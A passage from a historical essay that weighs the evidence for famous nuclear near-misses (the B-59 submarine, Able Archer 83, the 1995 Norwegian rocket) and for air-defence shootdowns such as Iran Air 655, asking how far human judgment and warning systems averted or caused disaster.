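In 2002 Burr and Blanton called Orlov's description of the order controversial and reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given it. Those commanders were not neutral. According to the National Security Archive, they tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years, and the report they drafted in December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59. The omission is weak evidence either way, because it would be expected both if nothing had happened and if the officers were protecting a captain who had lost control. They had reason to be careful. Dubivko recalls a commission that looked only for breaches of orders, and a marshal who, as he heard it, said he would rather have sunk than surfaced.

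Even if Savitsky did order his crew to ready the torpedo, that would not prove he meant to fire it. Burr and Blanton retell a similar episode on B-130, whose captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, while American ships were dropping charges. He did it to impress the political officer, and afterwards told his subordinates that he had no intention of using the nuclear torpedo "because we would go up with it if we did".

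The weapon was also not fully ready for combat and took time to prepare. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an article from CIMSEC, an American centre for maritime security, a designated officer slept beside each nuclear torpedo and was the only man with the keys to load it. An enraged captain would therefore have needed that officer's cooperation, and would have had to stay enraged until the torpedo was ready.

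Orlov, whose testimony made the case famous, thought the greater danger was an accident involving worn-out men and machines. Gizmodo goes well beyond his account, reporting that Savitsky, the captain, ordered the torpedo "to be launched at a U.S. aircraft carrier". Despite its title, The National Interest's *En Route to Cuba, a Russian Submarine Almost Destroyed the World* mentions the view that Savitsky had only lost his temper for a moment.

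### The three votes

The best-known version has a vote in it. Three officers had to agree before B-59 could fire, two said yes, and Arkhipov said no.

Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) present this requirement as a rule in the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort*. They write that the captain and the political officer had to agree on the other three submarines, while three senior officers had to agree on B-59. They give no source for this. The nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) gives a different version, in which the three men promised each other that if they could not reach their superiors, they would fire only if all of them voted for it. That would be a private pact, much weaker than a naval regulation. The same post cautions readers about the reliability of oral history.

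Orlov mentions neither a rule nor a vote in his recollections. In his account the captain, Savitsky, consults two colleagues and then makes the decision himself. Orlov also does not write that Maslennikov wanted to fire. Lewis and colleagues read him as suggesting that Maslennikov helped persuade Savitsky not to. If that is right, and if there was a vote, it went two to one against firing.

Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff. He was on B-59 because the brigade's staff had spread themselves among the submarines, and its commander was on B-4. Arkhipov held the same rank as Savitsky and a senior post in the brigade, which later writers could easily have turned into a formal veto.

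### Whether a captain could fire without Moscow

Chatham House's short explainer *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani 2016) states without qualification that all four submarines had authority to launch a nuclear attack independently of central command. The claim comes from the 2014 report, which bases its description of the orders on Ketov's testimony in Savranskaya's 2005 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*.

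CIMSEC quotes Ketov as saying that an admiral named Rassokha told the captains to use the nuclear torpedo if their hull was holed under water, if they came under fire on the surface and the hull was holed, or if Moscow ordered it. According to Ketov, Rassokha then suggested that they use the nuclear weapons first and work out the rest afterwards. The National Security Archive's 2012 account also refers to oral instructions to fire if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine.

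The explainer therefore has a basis, since two of those cases don't require an order from Moscow, but both require a hole in the hull. Lewis and colleagues write that for a submarine on the surface, being under fire was enough. B-59 might have met that looser condition, since aircraft were shooting around it, but no witness reports a hole. By the instructions as Ketov remembered them, Savitsky therefore had no authority to fire a nuclear torpedo that night.

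Other evidence suggests that captains never had the authority to fire a nuclear torpedo without orders. Isachenkov (2002), reporting on Mozgovoi's book for the Associated Press, writes that only a direct order from the defence minister could authorise firing one. On B-130, the officer guarding the weapon warned Shumkov that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Dubivko remembers waiting from hour to hour for Moscow's signal to begin combat. The battle instruction that Arkhipov quotes allowed a captain under armed attack to fire without an order, but only with conventional weapons.

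The accounts may be compatible. Perhaps the written orders allowed only Moscow to authorize nuclear use, and an admiral who expected the submarines to be out of contact gave the captains looser instructions before they sailed. That would explain why a captain and a weapons officer remembered different rules. It would also be more worrying than either rule alone, since a captain could have recalled the admiral's advice in a crisis. But the details of the oral instructions come mainly from Ketov, and Russia has not declassified its records of the submarine operation.

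### How the case differs from Petrov's

Arkhipov and Petrov faced opposite kinds of danger, though writers pair them because both stories can be told as "one man said no". In 1983 a computer reported an attack and Petrov doubted it. On B-59 an exhausted captain concluded from real explosions, not from a machine's false warning, that a war might have begun.

If Orlov or Ketov is right, the human in the loop was the source of the danger and a second person corrected him. The episode therefore supports requiring more than one person to agree before anyone fires, and making sure that warnings about signalling charges reach the people who will hear the charges. It does not show whether a program would have passed on a false alarm.

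The incident doesn't clearly favour people over machines either. A device that followed Ketov's version of the instructions would have kept the torpedo locked until sensors detected a hole in the hull. It would have prevented a launch that evening without Arkhipov having to persuade anyone. But if an American charge had accidentally torn the hull, the same device would have released the weapon, whereas a person might have hesitated.

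### How far one witness can carry a counterfactual

The claim that Arkhipov prevented a nuclear launch depends first on whether Savitsky called for the torpedo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before hearing any testimony we put the chance that he did at 20 percent, and that an officer is four times as likely to tell such a story if it is true as if it is false. Orlov's testimony then raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50 percent. A second, independent witness would raise them to 4:1, or 80 percent, but a witness who only repeated Orlov's account would leave them at 50 percent.

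Ketov's account falls somewhere between the two. He was not aboard B-59, and he spoke ten years after an international conference had made Orlov's story famous. But his version includes details that Orlov's does not, such as the blocked stairway, and these may have come from someone on the submarine. The differences between the stories make it less likely that he copied Orlov, but also less likely that either man has the details right.

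The claim is true only if several more things are true, and their probabilities multiply. The table continues with invented numbers, each conditional on the steps above it being true.

| Step | Invented probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| He meant to fire it and would not have calmed down unaided | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| The torpedo officer would have obeyed and the weapon would have worked | 0.5 | 0.09 |
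| Arkhipov, and not Maslennikov, made the difference | 0.7 | 0.063 |

On these figures, there is a 9 percent chance that somebody averted a nuclear launch and a 6 percent chance that it was Arkhipov. Other readers would choose different numbers, but the claim can't be more probable than its least probable step. Even if every later step were certain, its probability would be no higher than the 60 percent given to the testimony. More detail about Arkhipov's calm or Savitsky's fury doesn't raise that limit if it comes from the same witnesses.

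The ceiling applies only to the danger from the order by Savitsky, the captain. An accident with the torpedo, which Orlov feared more, could have happened with or without that order.

A 9 percent chance of a nuclear explosion among American warships would still be an appalling risk for one evening, particularly as Burr and Blanton think the United States would have retaliated with nuclear weapons. So the episode can justify strict controls on nuclear torpedoes even for someone who thinks the famous version is probably wrong.

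Petrov's case needs a much smaller discount at the first step, because General Votintsev also described the alarm. Its large discounts come later, on the question of whether anyone in Moscow would have fired.

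## Able Archer 83 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995: was there a danger to avert?

Few new sources on B-59 have appeared since the story became famous, but a good deal of evidence about two later episodes came out afterwards. In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet forces went on alert. In January 1995 a Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Nobody fired in either case, and historians disagree about whether anybody came close.

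### The exercise and the Soviet alert

Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practised decisions and messages while few troops moved. It concluded Autumn Forge, a season of much larger NATO manoeuvres. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, by the historian Simon Miles (2021), opens with the exercise's script. In it, war starts in Yemen and spreads to Syria and Iran, and by the autumn Moscow has taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On 4 November Soviet troops cross into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO responds with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe, and finally with an all-out attack.

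The best description of what Soviet forces did comes from Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe at the time. He gave it in a classified memorandum in January 1989, shortly before he retired. The State Department published the text in a 2021 volume of its documentary history, and the National Security Archive has posted the relevant appendix.

On the evening of 2 November, according to American intercepts, the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order covered the whole force, it put at least 108 aircraft on alert. One squadron asked to fly without its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that its crews were loading real weapons in a combination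 they had never carried before. A second intercept report, dated 2 December, described an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army, ordered by the head of the Soviet air forces, with preparations for "immediate use of nuclear weapons".

*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists further steps from a secret American review. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. The Soviet side flew more than 36 intelligence missions against the exercise and stopped all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat.

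The alert was limited. Two American intelligence officials who answered Perroots's memorandum wrote that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted such a posture. Chatham House describes a much larger response, in which intercontinental missiles moved to their launch sites and missile submarines sailed under the Arctic ice. But Sergei Akhromeev, then first deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, denied that there had been a general alert.

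Even the dates of Able Archer are disputed. The December intercept report dated the exercise to 2–11 November, and Perroots remembered it starting on the 3rd. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to *Survival*, cites an Air Force report against the 2–11 November dating. Miles's longer study, *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), gives 7–11 November. If this is right, the Soviet alert began five days before the exercise, so nothing during the exercise can have caused it. Soviet commanders could still have been preparing for an exercise they knew was coming, or reacting to the manoeuvres before it.

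### What Perroots knew

Perroots read about the East German alert on 5 November and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that it was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether he should raise the readiness of American aircraft. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because there was too little evidence to justify a real alert. The report on nuclear preparations came four weeks later. Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given had he known then what he learned later.

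Popular writers have paired Perroots with Petrov. *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, in The Conversation, says both men ignored warnings, did nothing and perhaps prevented a war. This misdescribes both. Petrov telephoned his superiors to report a false alarm. Perroots had received no warning of a nuclear alert to ignore. He told his commander what information he had and interpreted it calmly.

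The two officials who answered him described it as a paradox that Perroots believed he had made the correct judgment for the wrong reasons. He worried that another officer in his place, with better intelligence, might recommend a precautionary alert and start an escalation. His concern had a basis in the account of Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer who spied for Britain, who had said that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to come from the alert stage NATO State Orange. American forces were simulating that stage when Minter asked his question, so real preparations on top of the simulated ones could have looked like the attack itself.

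This is awkward for the argument that people should judge warnings because they know things a machine doesn't. The interception network held the alarming facts, while Perroots had a reassuring but incomplete picture. If a program built to combine intelligence quickly had given him all the intelligence on 5 November, he might have recommended the alert. Neither he nor the program would have known how Soviet officers would interpret an alert, and he had received no guidance on that.

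Perroots does deserve credit for something narrower, which is declining to match an opponent's alert on partial evidence. That is a sensible habit that an air force could write into its rules. Chatham House credits him with trusting his instinct over standard procedure, which it says required both generals to notify their superiors. But the two officials say raising the alert was at Minter's discretion, so it isn't clear that anyone departed from procedure.

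Chatham House also points out that the American warning system raised no alarm while Soviet forces were mobilising, and concludes that automated warning needs human supervision. According to Perroots, part of the failure occurred because nobody had arranged for the most secret intercepts to reach the centre in West Germany that needed them, which he fixed afterwards. That was a human mistake, and the lack of those intercepts may have helped to keep things calm.

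The anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, on 7 November, made the evidence harder to interpret. Perroots's analysts could explain the quiet Soviet airfields by the holiday, and he later suggested moving the annual exercise away from it. Sir Robert Armstrong, Britain's cabinet secretary, concluded instead that an alert during a major holiday was unlikely to be routine. Some Soviet missile sites also raised their readiness, and officers there were told that the holiday was the reason.

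### The review of 1990

Perroots sent his memorandum to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that the White House appoints. Its staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The board reported in February 1990, and the National Security Archive obtained the report in October 2015 after a 12-year effort.

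The board mainly criticized the American intelligence agencies. In two 1984 estimates, their analysts had judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that the talk of war was propaganda. They reasoned in part that Moscow would have alerted more than selected air units if it had feared an attack. The board objected that the analysts had never specified what precautions they would have expected from a frightened Soviet Union. The objection is a good one, because without such a standard nobody could tell whether the actual alert was too small to indicate fear.

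The board expressed its findings with varying confidence. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets. It was less certain that the United States had put relations on a hair trigger or that Soviet military leaders had feared a disguised attack, writing "may" in both cases, and it found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. It granted that reasonable people could disagree about the 1984 estimates and was more troubled by how the analysts had reached them.

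Journalists and commentators mostly left out the qualifications. The World's *Declassified document shows how close US and Soviet Union came* (2015) said the report showed "just how close we came to nuclear Armageddon". In The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure?*, an analyst who had earlier written of a world on the edge of the abyss read the report as a damning judgment of American ignorance. But the board had interviewed no Soviet officials, and much of what it knew about fear in Moscow came from Gordievsky.

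### What the Eastern files contain

Miles searched archives in the former Soviet bloc and found very little fear of Able Archer. He argues that most of the evidence for a near-war consists of Gordievsky's recollections, which Gordievsky published in several versions between 1988 and 1995. They centre on an urgent telegram that he said Moscow sent on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found a copy, and KGB officers who were at the Washington embassy don't remember such a telegram. Mark Kramer, another Cold War historian whose findings Miles reports, thinks Gordievsky probably misinterpreted a message that passed on rumours.

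The board had treated RYaN, the Soviet programme for spotting signs of a surprise attack, as a major reason for Soviet alarm. Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A KGB institute was trying to build a computer system that would weigh signs such as unusually full car parks in Washington, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. Officials were still arguing about which signs to include and finished the list of 292 only in 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions had not yet been made.

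The board's account of the computer is hard to reconcile with this. According to Jones and colleagues, it held 40,000 weighted factors and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of America's. The board may have been describing a different part of the same effort, but a figure for relative power is little help in judging whether an attack is imminent. Soviet officials could be as sceptical of such machines as Petrov was. One senior party official remarked that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and saw no reason to trust a Soviet system more.

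The Soviet bloc largely knew what to expect from the exercise itself. An East German military summary described the script beforehand, including the five days of nuclear use, and explained that the escalation served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. The Stasi, the East German security ministry, had a spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no preparations for war. The Czechoslovak military's report on the whole season gave Able Archer little more than a page.

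For evidence about the Soviet leadership, Miles relies partly on Kramer's study of the Politburo. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. On 24 November its members decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft to stray into their airspace, which would be a strange decision if they had just feared a surprise attack. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was too ill to attend, but his security staff recalled no emergency visits to his bedside. The Politburo had held an emergency session in September over the Korean airliner, so it could have held another. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said that Able Archer never came before the Politburo.

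Miles also writes that the General Staff immediately accepted Petrov's dismissal of the September alarm, whereas commanders who constantly feared an attack would have challenged it.

### Replies to the sceptics

Miles makes a strong case that Soviet leaders did not consider striking first. His account of the air force alert is weaker.

He treats Gordievsky as the source of the story, but the evidence for the alert comes from American interceptions of Soviet military traffic, so it doesn't depend on whether Gordievsky read his telegrams correctly. Perroots stressed more than once that Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert.

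Miles explains the alert as an ordinary response to big manoeuvres, meant partly to remind Washington that Soviet forces were ready. American intelligence took about a week to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, and learned of the nuclear preparations only in December. Soviet commanders may have overestimated how closely the Americans were watching, but the month's delay made the alert a poor signal to Washington.

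Miles adds that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to nuclear weapons, and that a frightened military would have stayed ready. But according to the board, Soviet flights were suspended until the 10th, and Perroots recalled photographs of fully armed fighters in East Germany on about the 9th. Miles elsewhere describes all of 7–11 November as the period of nuclear use. The available dates are not exact enough to support his point about timing.

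The lack of any sign of fear in the Politburo files is better evidence, but its strength depends on which files are still closed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian saw a 50% chance that Soviet leaders feared a disguised attack. If such fear had a 90% chance of leaving a trace in the open files, finding none lowers the probability to about 9%. If the important papers are in the KGB's archives, which have never been generally open, the chance of a trace might be only 50%, and the probability falls only to about 33%. Retired Soviet officers almost all deny that there was a scare, but they also have some reason not to remember panic. East German and Czechoslovak officials might not have known what the Soviet air force was preparing for.

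The State Department volume concludes that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted to Able Archer differently than to earlier exercises, but that it "remains unclear" whether this came from a real belief in an American first strike. That is probably the fairest verdict on the alert. Both sides may also be partly right. An air force can arm its aircraft against an attack it considers very unlikely, so commanders may have taken serious precautions while the Politburo discussed the economy.

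The Soviet alert does not by itself show that a launch was possible. For a launch to follow, the United States would have had to respond with an alert of its own, Soviet officers to read that as an attack, and Soviet leaders to meet and choose to strike first. Nobody has shown that even the first of these steps happened.

That doesn't mean 1983 was safe. Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, asks how close conditions that year were to producing a war and how likely Able Archer was to trigger one. If Miles is right, the exercise was a weak trigger, since Warsaw Pact observers had seen similar ones before. In that case, the absence of war tells us little about what would have happened in a real crisis. Torigian suggests that Petrov's alarm may be the more revealing test of stability, because there the Soviet military received an actual report of an attack.

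### A research rocket and a briefcase

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was a Black Brant XII, much larger than any rocket they had launched from there before. It flew towards the North Pole, climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and passed through the field of view of a Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula. According to Chatham House, its radar signature resembled that of a Trident missile launched from an American submarine.

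On 21 December Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch in a letter to neighbouring countries, including Russia, that gave the launch site, the areas where parts of the rocket would fall and a window from 15 January to 10 February. Chatham House records one claim that the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass the letter to the military, and another, from the American senator Pat Roberts, that it got lost in the mail. Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the radar crew, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, never received it.

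In the popular version, Yeltsin heard of the missile within minutes and became the first Russian or Soviet leader to activate the Cheget, the terminal in his nuclear briefcase, in response to an alert. He then had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A single missile could reasonably cause concern. Russian officers apparently considered that it might be meant to blind their radars with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger strike, or to hit the submarine bases on the Kola peninsula. An American submarine had collided with a Russian one in the Arctic two years earlier.

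Podvig accepts that the radar detected the rocket, that the system probably generated an alarm and that the news reached some command centre in Moscow, but he doubts most of the rest of the story. It began when the news agency Interfax reported that Russian missile defences had shot the missile down. Russia had no such defences in the region, and Interfax withdrew the report about an hour later. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the Cheget to talk to his military leaders, but no knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on the 25th.

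There is also some evidence that officers demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Podvig cites a 2014 message to him from Bruce Blair, who criticized rapid launch and so had little reason to make the episode look harmless.

Podvig argues that even if the leaders held a conference call on the 25th, they could at most have issued the preliminary command, as in 1983, and no account claims that they did. This argument is weaker than his doubts about the briefcase because, unlike them, it assumes that the Soviet procedure was still in force in 1995. Chatham House reports both versions and notes that official documents are scarce.

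The doubts also change what the case can show about human judgment. In the popular version, Yeltsin prevents a war by choosing not to fire. If the briefcase reached him a day late, he had no such decision to make. The radar correctly detected a large rocket. The failure was in the delivery of a letter, and Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

They also undercut the one-in-three chance of a launch that Barrett and colleagues calculated from this single case. If the alarm never reached Yeltsin in time, they have no case left to count, and the same formula gives one in two. The estimate rises because they had counted the rocket as an occasion when a leader held back. Alarms that reach a leader would also be rarer than they had assumed.

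### How the two stories grew

Gordievsky first told his British handlers about Soviet fears in secret. The story of Able Archer became public in 1988, in a book of profiles of Soviet defectors that gave no sources and described the Kremlin pressing "what came close to a panic button". By 1997 a CIA historian had noted how much the story depended on one man's testimony, but this had little effect on later books and television. Gordievsky later told a biographer that the exercise was a sign of mounting paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

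| | Able Archer 83 | Norwegian rocket |
|---|---|---|
| First public account | A 1988 book based on Gordievsky | A news agency report, withdrawn within about an hour |
| Dramatic version | Soviet leaders took the exercise for an attack and prepared to strike first | Yeltsin opened his briefcase and had minutes to decide |
| Evidence against it | Eastern bloc files, Politburo agendas, denials by Soviet officers | No independent confirmation, and signs of a demonstration the next day |
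| Evidence for it | Intercepts of an unusual air force alert with nuclear preparations | Yeltsin's own statement |
| What is fairly secure | Some air units went on alert | The radar detected the rocket, and the news reached Moscow |

Some of the new material on Able Archer makes the danger look greater, and some makes it look smaller. In 2013 the National Security Archive published the first official NATO and Air Force summaries of the exercise, which confirmed that it had included new features. Jones and colleagues list some that might have alarmed an observer, such as new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and American aircraft taxiing with realistic dummy warheads. The 2015 release made the Soviet alert look more serious, the Eastern files made the leaders look calmer, and Perroots's memorandum, printed in 2021, showed how little he had known when he gave his advice. The evidence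 that weakens the rocket story was already public in 1995. Podvig's source for the withdrawn report is a British newspaper article of 3 February 1995, nine days after the launch.

Popular accounts mostly repeat the alarming evidence and leave out the rest. In 2022, two years after Miles's longer study, Chatham House still wrote that the exercise had raised tensions to the point where a nuclear attack "could easily have been provoked", although it acknowledged the dispute about what Soviet leaders believed. In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, a student article, Kalanyos (2026) uses Able Archer as a leading example of nuclear luck and argues that such experiences made leaders more careful.

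That last idea could be true even if the danger was imaginary, since leaders act on what they believe. Torigian attributes part of Reagan's turn towards better relations with Moscow to the president's belief in a Soviet war scare. But Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said in 1988 that the change was long planned and that Gordievsky's reports had not caused it.

Anyone who cites a near-miss as evidence assumes that the episode could have led to a launch. That assumption is therefore provisional, and new documents can strengthen or weaken it. Secret American files about Soviet fears turned out to be a poor guide to what Soviet leaders thought, even though officials with high clearances had compiled them. Neither side has released comparable documents about Petrov's alarm.

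## Cases the retelling leaves out: when human judgment failed

Every nuclear alarm so far has ended without a launch, but air defence crews, who have minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, have shot down airliners and aircraft from their own side. Official investigators have worked out what the people involved believed, and when.

The grid below sorts cases by whether a person overrode or accepted what the system indicated and by how the episode ended, and Petrov's case occupies one cell.

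| | Ended well | Ended badly |
|---|---|---|
| Person overrode the system | Petrov, 1983 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
| Person accepted the system | Aircraft that crews identify correctly every day | Patriot losses, 2003; Ukraine International 752, 2020 |

Two other cases don't fit the grid: the shooting down of Korean Air Lines 007 in 1983 and the Hawaii missile alert of 2018. People made those mistakes with no machine assessment to accept or override.

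### Korean Air Lines 007

On 31 August 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Korean Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul strayed into Soviet airspace. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, reported on the case in 1993, after Moscow had handed over the flight recorders. Its *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* reports no evidence that the crew noticed the error, which lasted more than five hours.

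Soviet fighters tried and failed to intercept the plane over the Kamchatka peninsula at about 16:40 UTC. Others caught up with it near Sakhalin island from about 18:00. At 18:26 a pilot shot it down on the orders of ground controllers, who assumed it was an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft. All 269 people on board died. ICAO's Council released the report without endorsing it, according to UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993), a telegram from British diplomats. These are therefore the investigators' findings, not a verdict agreed by governments.

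The Soviet command had an hour and three-quarters after the first attempted interception, and had fighters near the plane for the last 26 minutes, but it kept to a wrong assumption. The speed of modern systems, which the Carnegie Council essay stresses, therefore does not explain this case.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai. The flight left 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft.

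Captain William Rogers decided to fire. He was concentrating on the gunboats and relied for the air picture on the officer beside him, who relied on petty officers at consoles. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), one operator picked up a military transponder code and announced an F-14 fighter. He had left his equipment set to the area around the airfield, so the code probably came from another aircraft there. Another officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

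In the last minute a petty officer kept reporting that the plane was descending towards the ship, although the ship's radar data showed it climbing steadily. The officer who passed this to Rogers could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him but didn't, and later explained that he had "no reason to doubt" his men. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat.

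The investigators brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's memories differed from the recorded data. The two experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The investigation concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, thought the last altitude report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also reviewed them and doubted that any single report would have been decisive. Both thought Rogers had acted reasonably given what he had been told.

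Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to do that. The big screens in front of Rogers also did not show altitude. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is therefore too simple when it says that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected its answer.

The system may also have helped cause the altitude error. In *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a navy historian's account, Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474. The computer had since reassigned that number to an American jet descending towards its carrier, so the answer that 4474 was descending at 450 knots described the jet, not the airliner. The 1988 investigators could not fully explain the error, but their log partly supports Cox. About two minutes before the launch, an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds,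 when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, but it was actually about 385.

Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides had seen the same aircraft climbing, with none of the radar emissions he would expect from an F-14, and correctly judged it to be no threat. Cox writes that Carlson did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the more advanced Aegis system gave the Vincennes a better picture.

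Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. He said the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation found it at 10,000 feet, climbing and inside the corridor. The investigators could correct the account because the ship had recorded its data. One operator remembered 7,800 feet and told them he could not get the figure out of his mind. The tapes showed the plane at about 12,900 feet when the ship launched its missiles, and at 7,800 only after they had hit. Nobody can check Petrov's memories of his screens in this way.

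### Patriot crews, Tehran and Hawaii

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the losses to a series of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started the series, and the established practice of favouring automatic settings made it worse. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the plane's path changed, so waiting could have saved the Tornado even if nobody had doubted the machine.

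On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 as it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, so an airliner climbing away from the city appeared to be approaching it. The operator was supposed to get permission from his command centre before firing, but the radio link failed and he fired without permission. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Canada, which lost many citizens on the flight, rejected the Iranian explanation as incomplete. If that explanation is right, the operator accepted a false reading that his own unit had caused.

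On 13 January 2018 an officer at Hawaii's emergency agency sent a message to phones across the state announcing an incoming ballistic missile, though no sensor had reported one. Federal communications investigators found that a supervisor had started a drill with a recording that included the words "this is not a drill". The officer took it for a real warning, although his colleagues understood that it was an exercise, and he confirmed the alert when the software prompted him. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The nuclear warning chain was separate from this office, so the mistake could not have led to a launch, but it shows that a person can cause a false alarm as well as catch one.

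### Choosing cases by how they ended

Writers retell Petrov's story because of how it ended, which researchers call selection on the outcome. A collection of only the cases in which an officer caught a false alarm will have a success rate of 100 percent, whether officers catch nine in ten or one in ten.

A collection of disasters has the opposite selection bias, so the five cases here can't show that people usually fail. Investigators write long reports about an airliner that a crew shot down, but not about one that a crew checked again and left alone. The crew of the Vincennes had tracked earlier commercial flights without firing on them, and the investigation report mentions those flights only to explain why Iran Air 655 seemed different.

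A fair count would start with everything the system reported, whatever happened next. Let *w* be the share of its reports that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong reports that a person corrects, and *s* the share of correct reports that the person mistakenly overrides. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the person improves the result only when

*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *s*

If one report in 100 is wrong and the person corrects 90 percent of the wrong ones, the person does more good than harm only by overriding fewer than about 0.9 percent of the correct ones. Petrov's case counts as one success in *c*, and the Vincennes counts, roughly, as a failure in *s*. Nobody has the full counts for either kind of system. The condition is looser for nuclear warnings, where believing a false report is the worse error.

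### Whether air defence resembles nuclear warning

Defenders of the human role can object that shooting at a nearby aircraft is a poor model for judging a missile warning, and the two do differ in several ways. Rogers had less than four minutes and the Patriot crew about one, whereas the American chain has roughly 20 minutes before a president must order a launch if missiles are to be fired before impact. A nuclear missile attack is also a much rarer threat. Hostile aircraft were common in the Persian Gulf in 1988, but no warning of a nuclear missile attack has ever been true, so an officer should start out much more sceptical of one.

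The consequences differ too. A captain who waits too long can lose his ship. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the frigate did not fire back. The navy then clarified its rules, stressing that commanders did not have to wait until someone shot at them. The investigation of the Vincennes lists the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision. The failure of the Stark's crew to recognise a real attack had made other crews readier to fire. Nuclear officers have had no comparable experience to make them readier to fire.

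The number of layers of human review is a weaker objection, because the Vincennes had several too. A petty officer reported to an officer, who reported to the captain, who obtained approval from an admiral elsewhere. The admiral's staff did not have time to verify the ship's reports, so everyone above the console operators relied on the same mistaken information. Nuclear warning has an advantage if its command centres compare data from separate sensors, as the American posts did in June 1980.

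Error rates in air defence are therefore almost no guide to error rates in nuclear warning. The kinds of mistakes people make are more likely to carry over, because they don't depend on the weapon. Expecting an attack can change what someone sees on a screen, subordinates can sound more certain than their data allow, and a person with the right answer can defer to a system that seems better. The two settings also become more alike in a grave crisis, when leaders expect an attack and a launch-on-warning posture makes them afraid to wait.

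### How often people follow wrong advice

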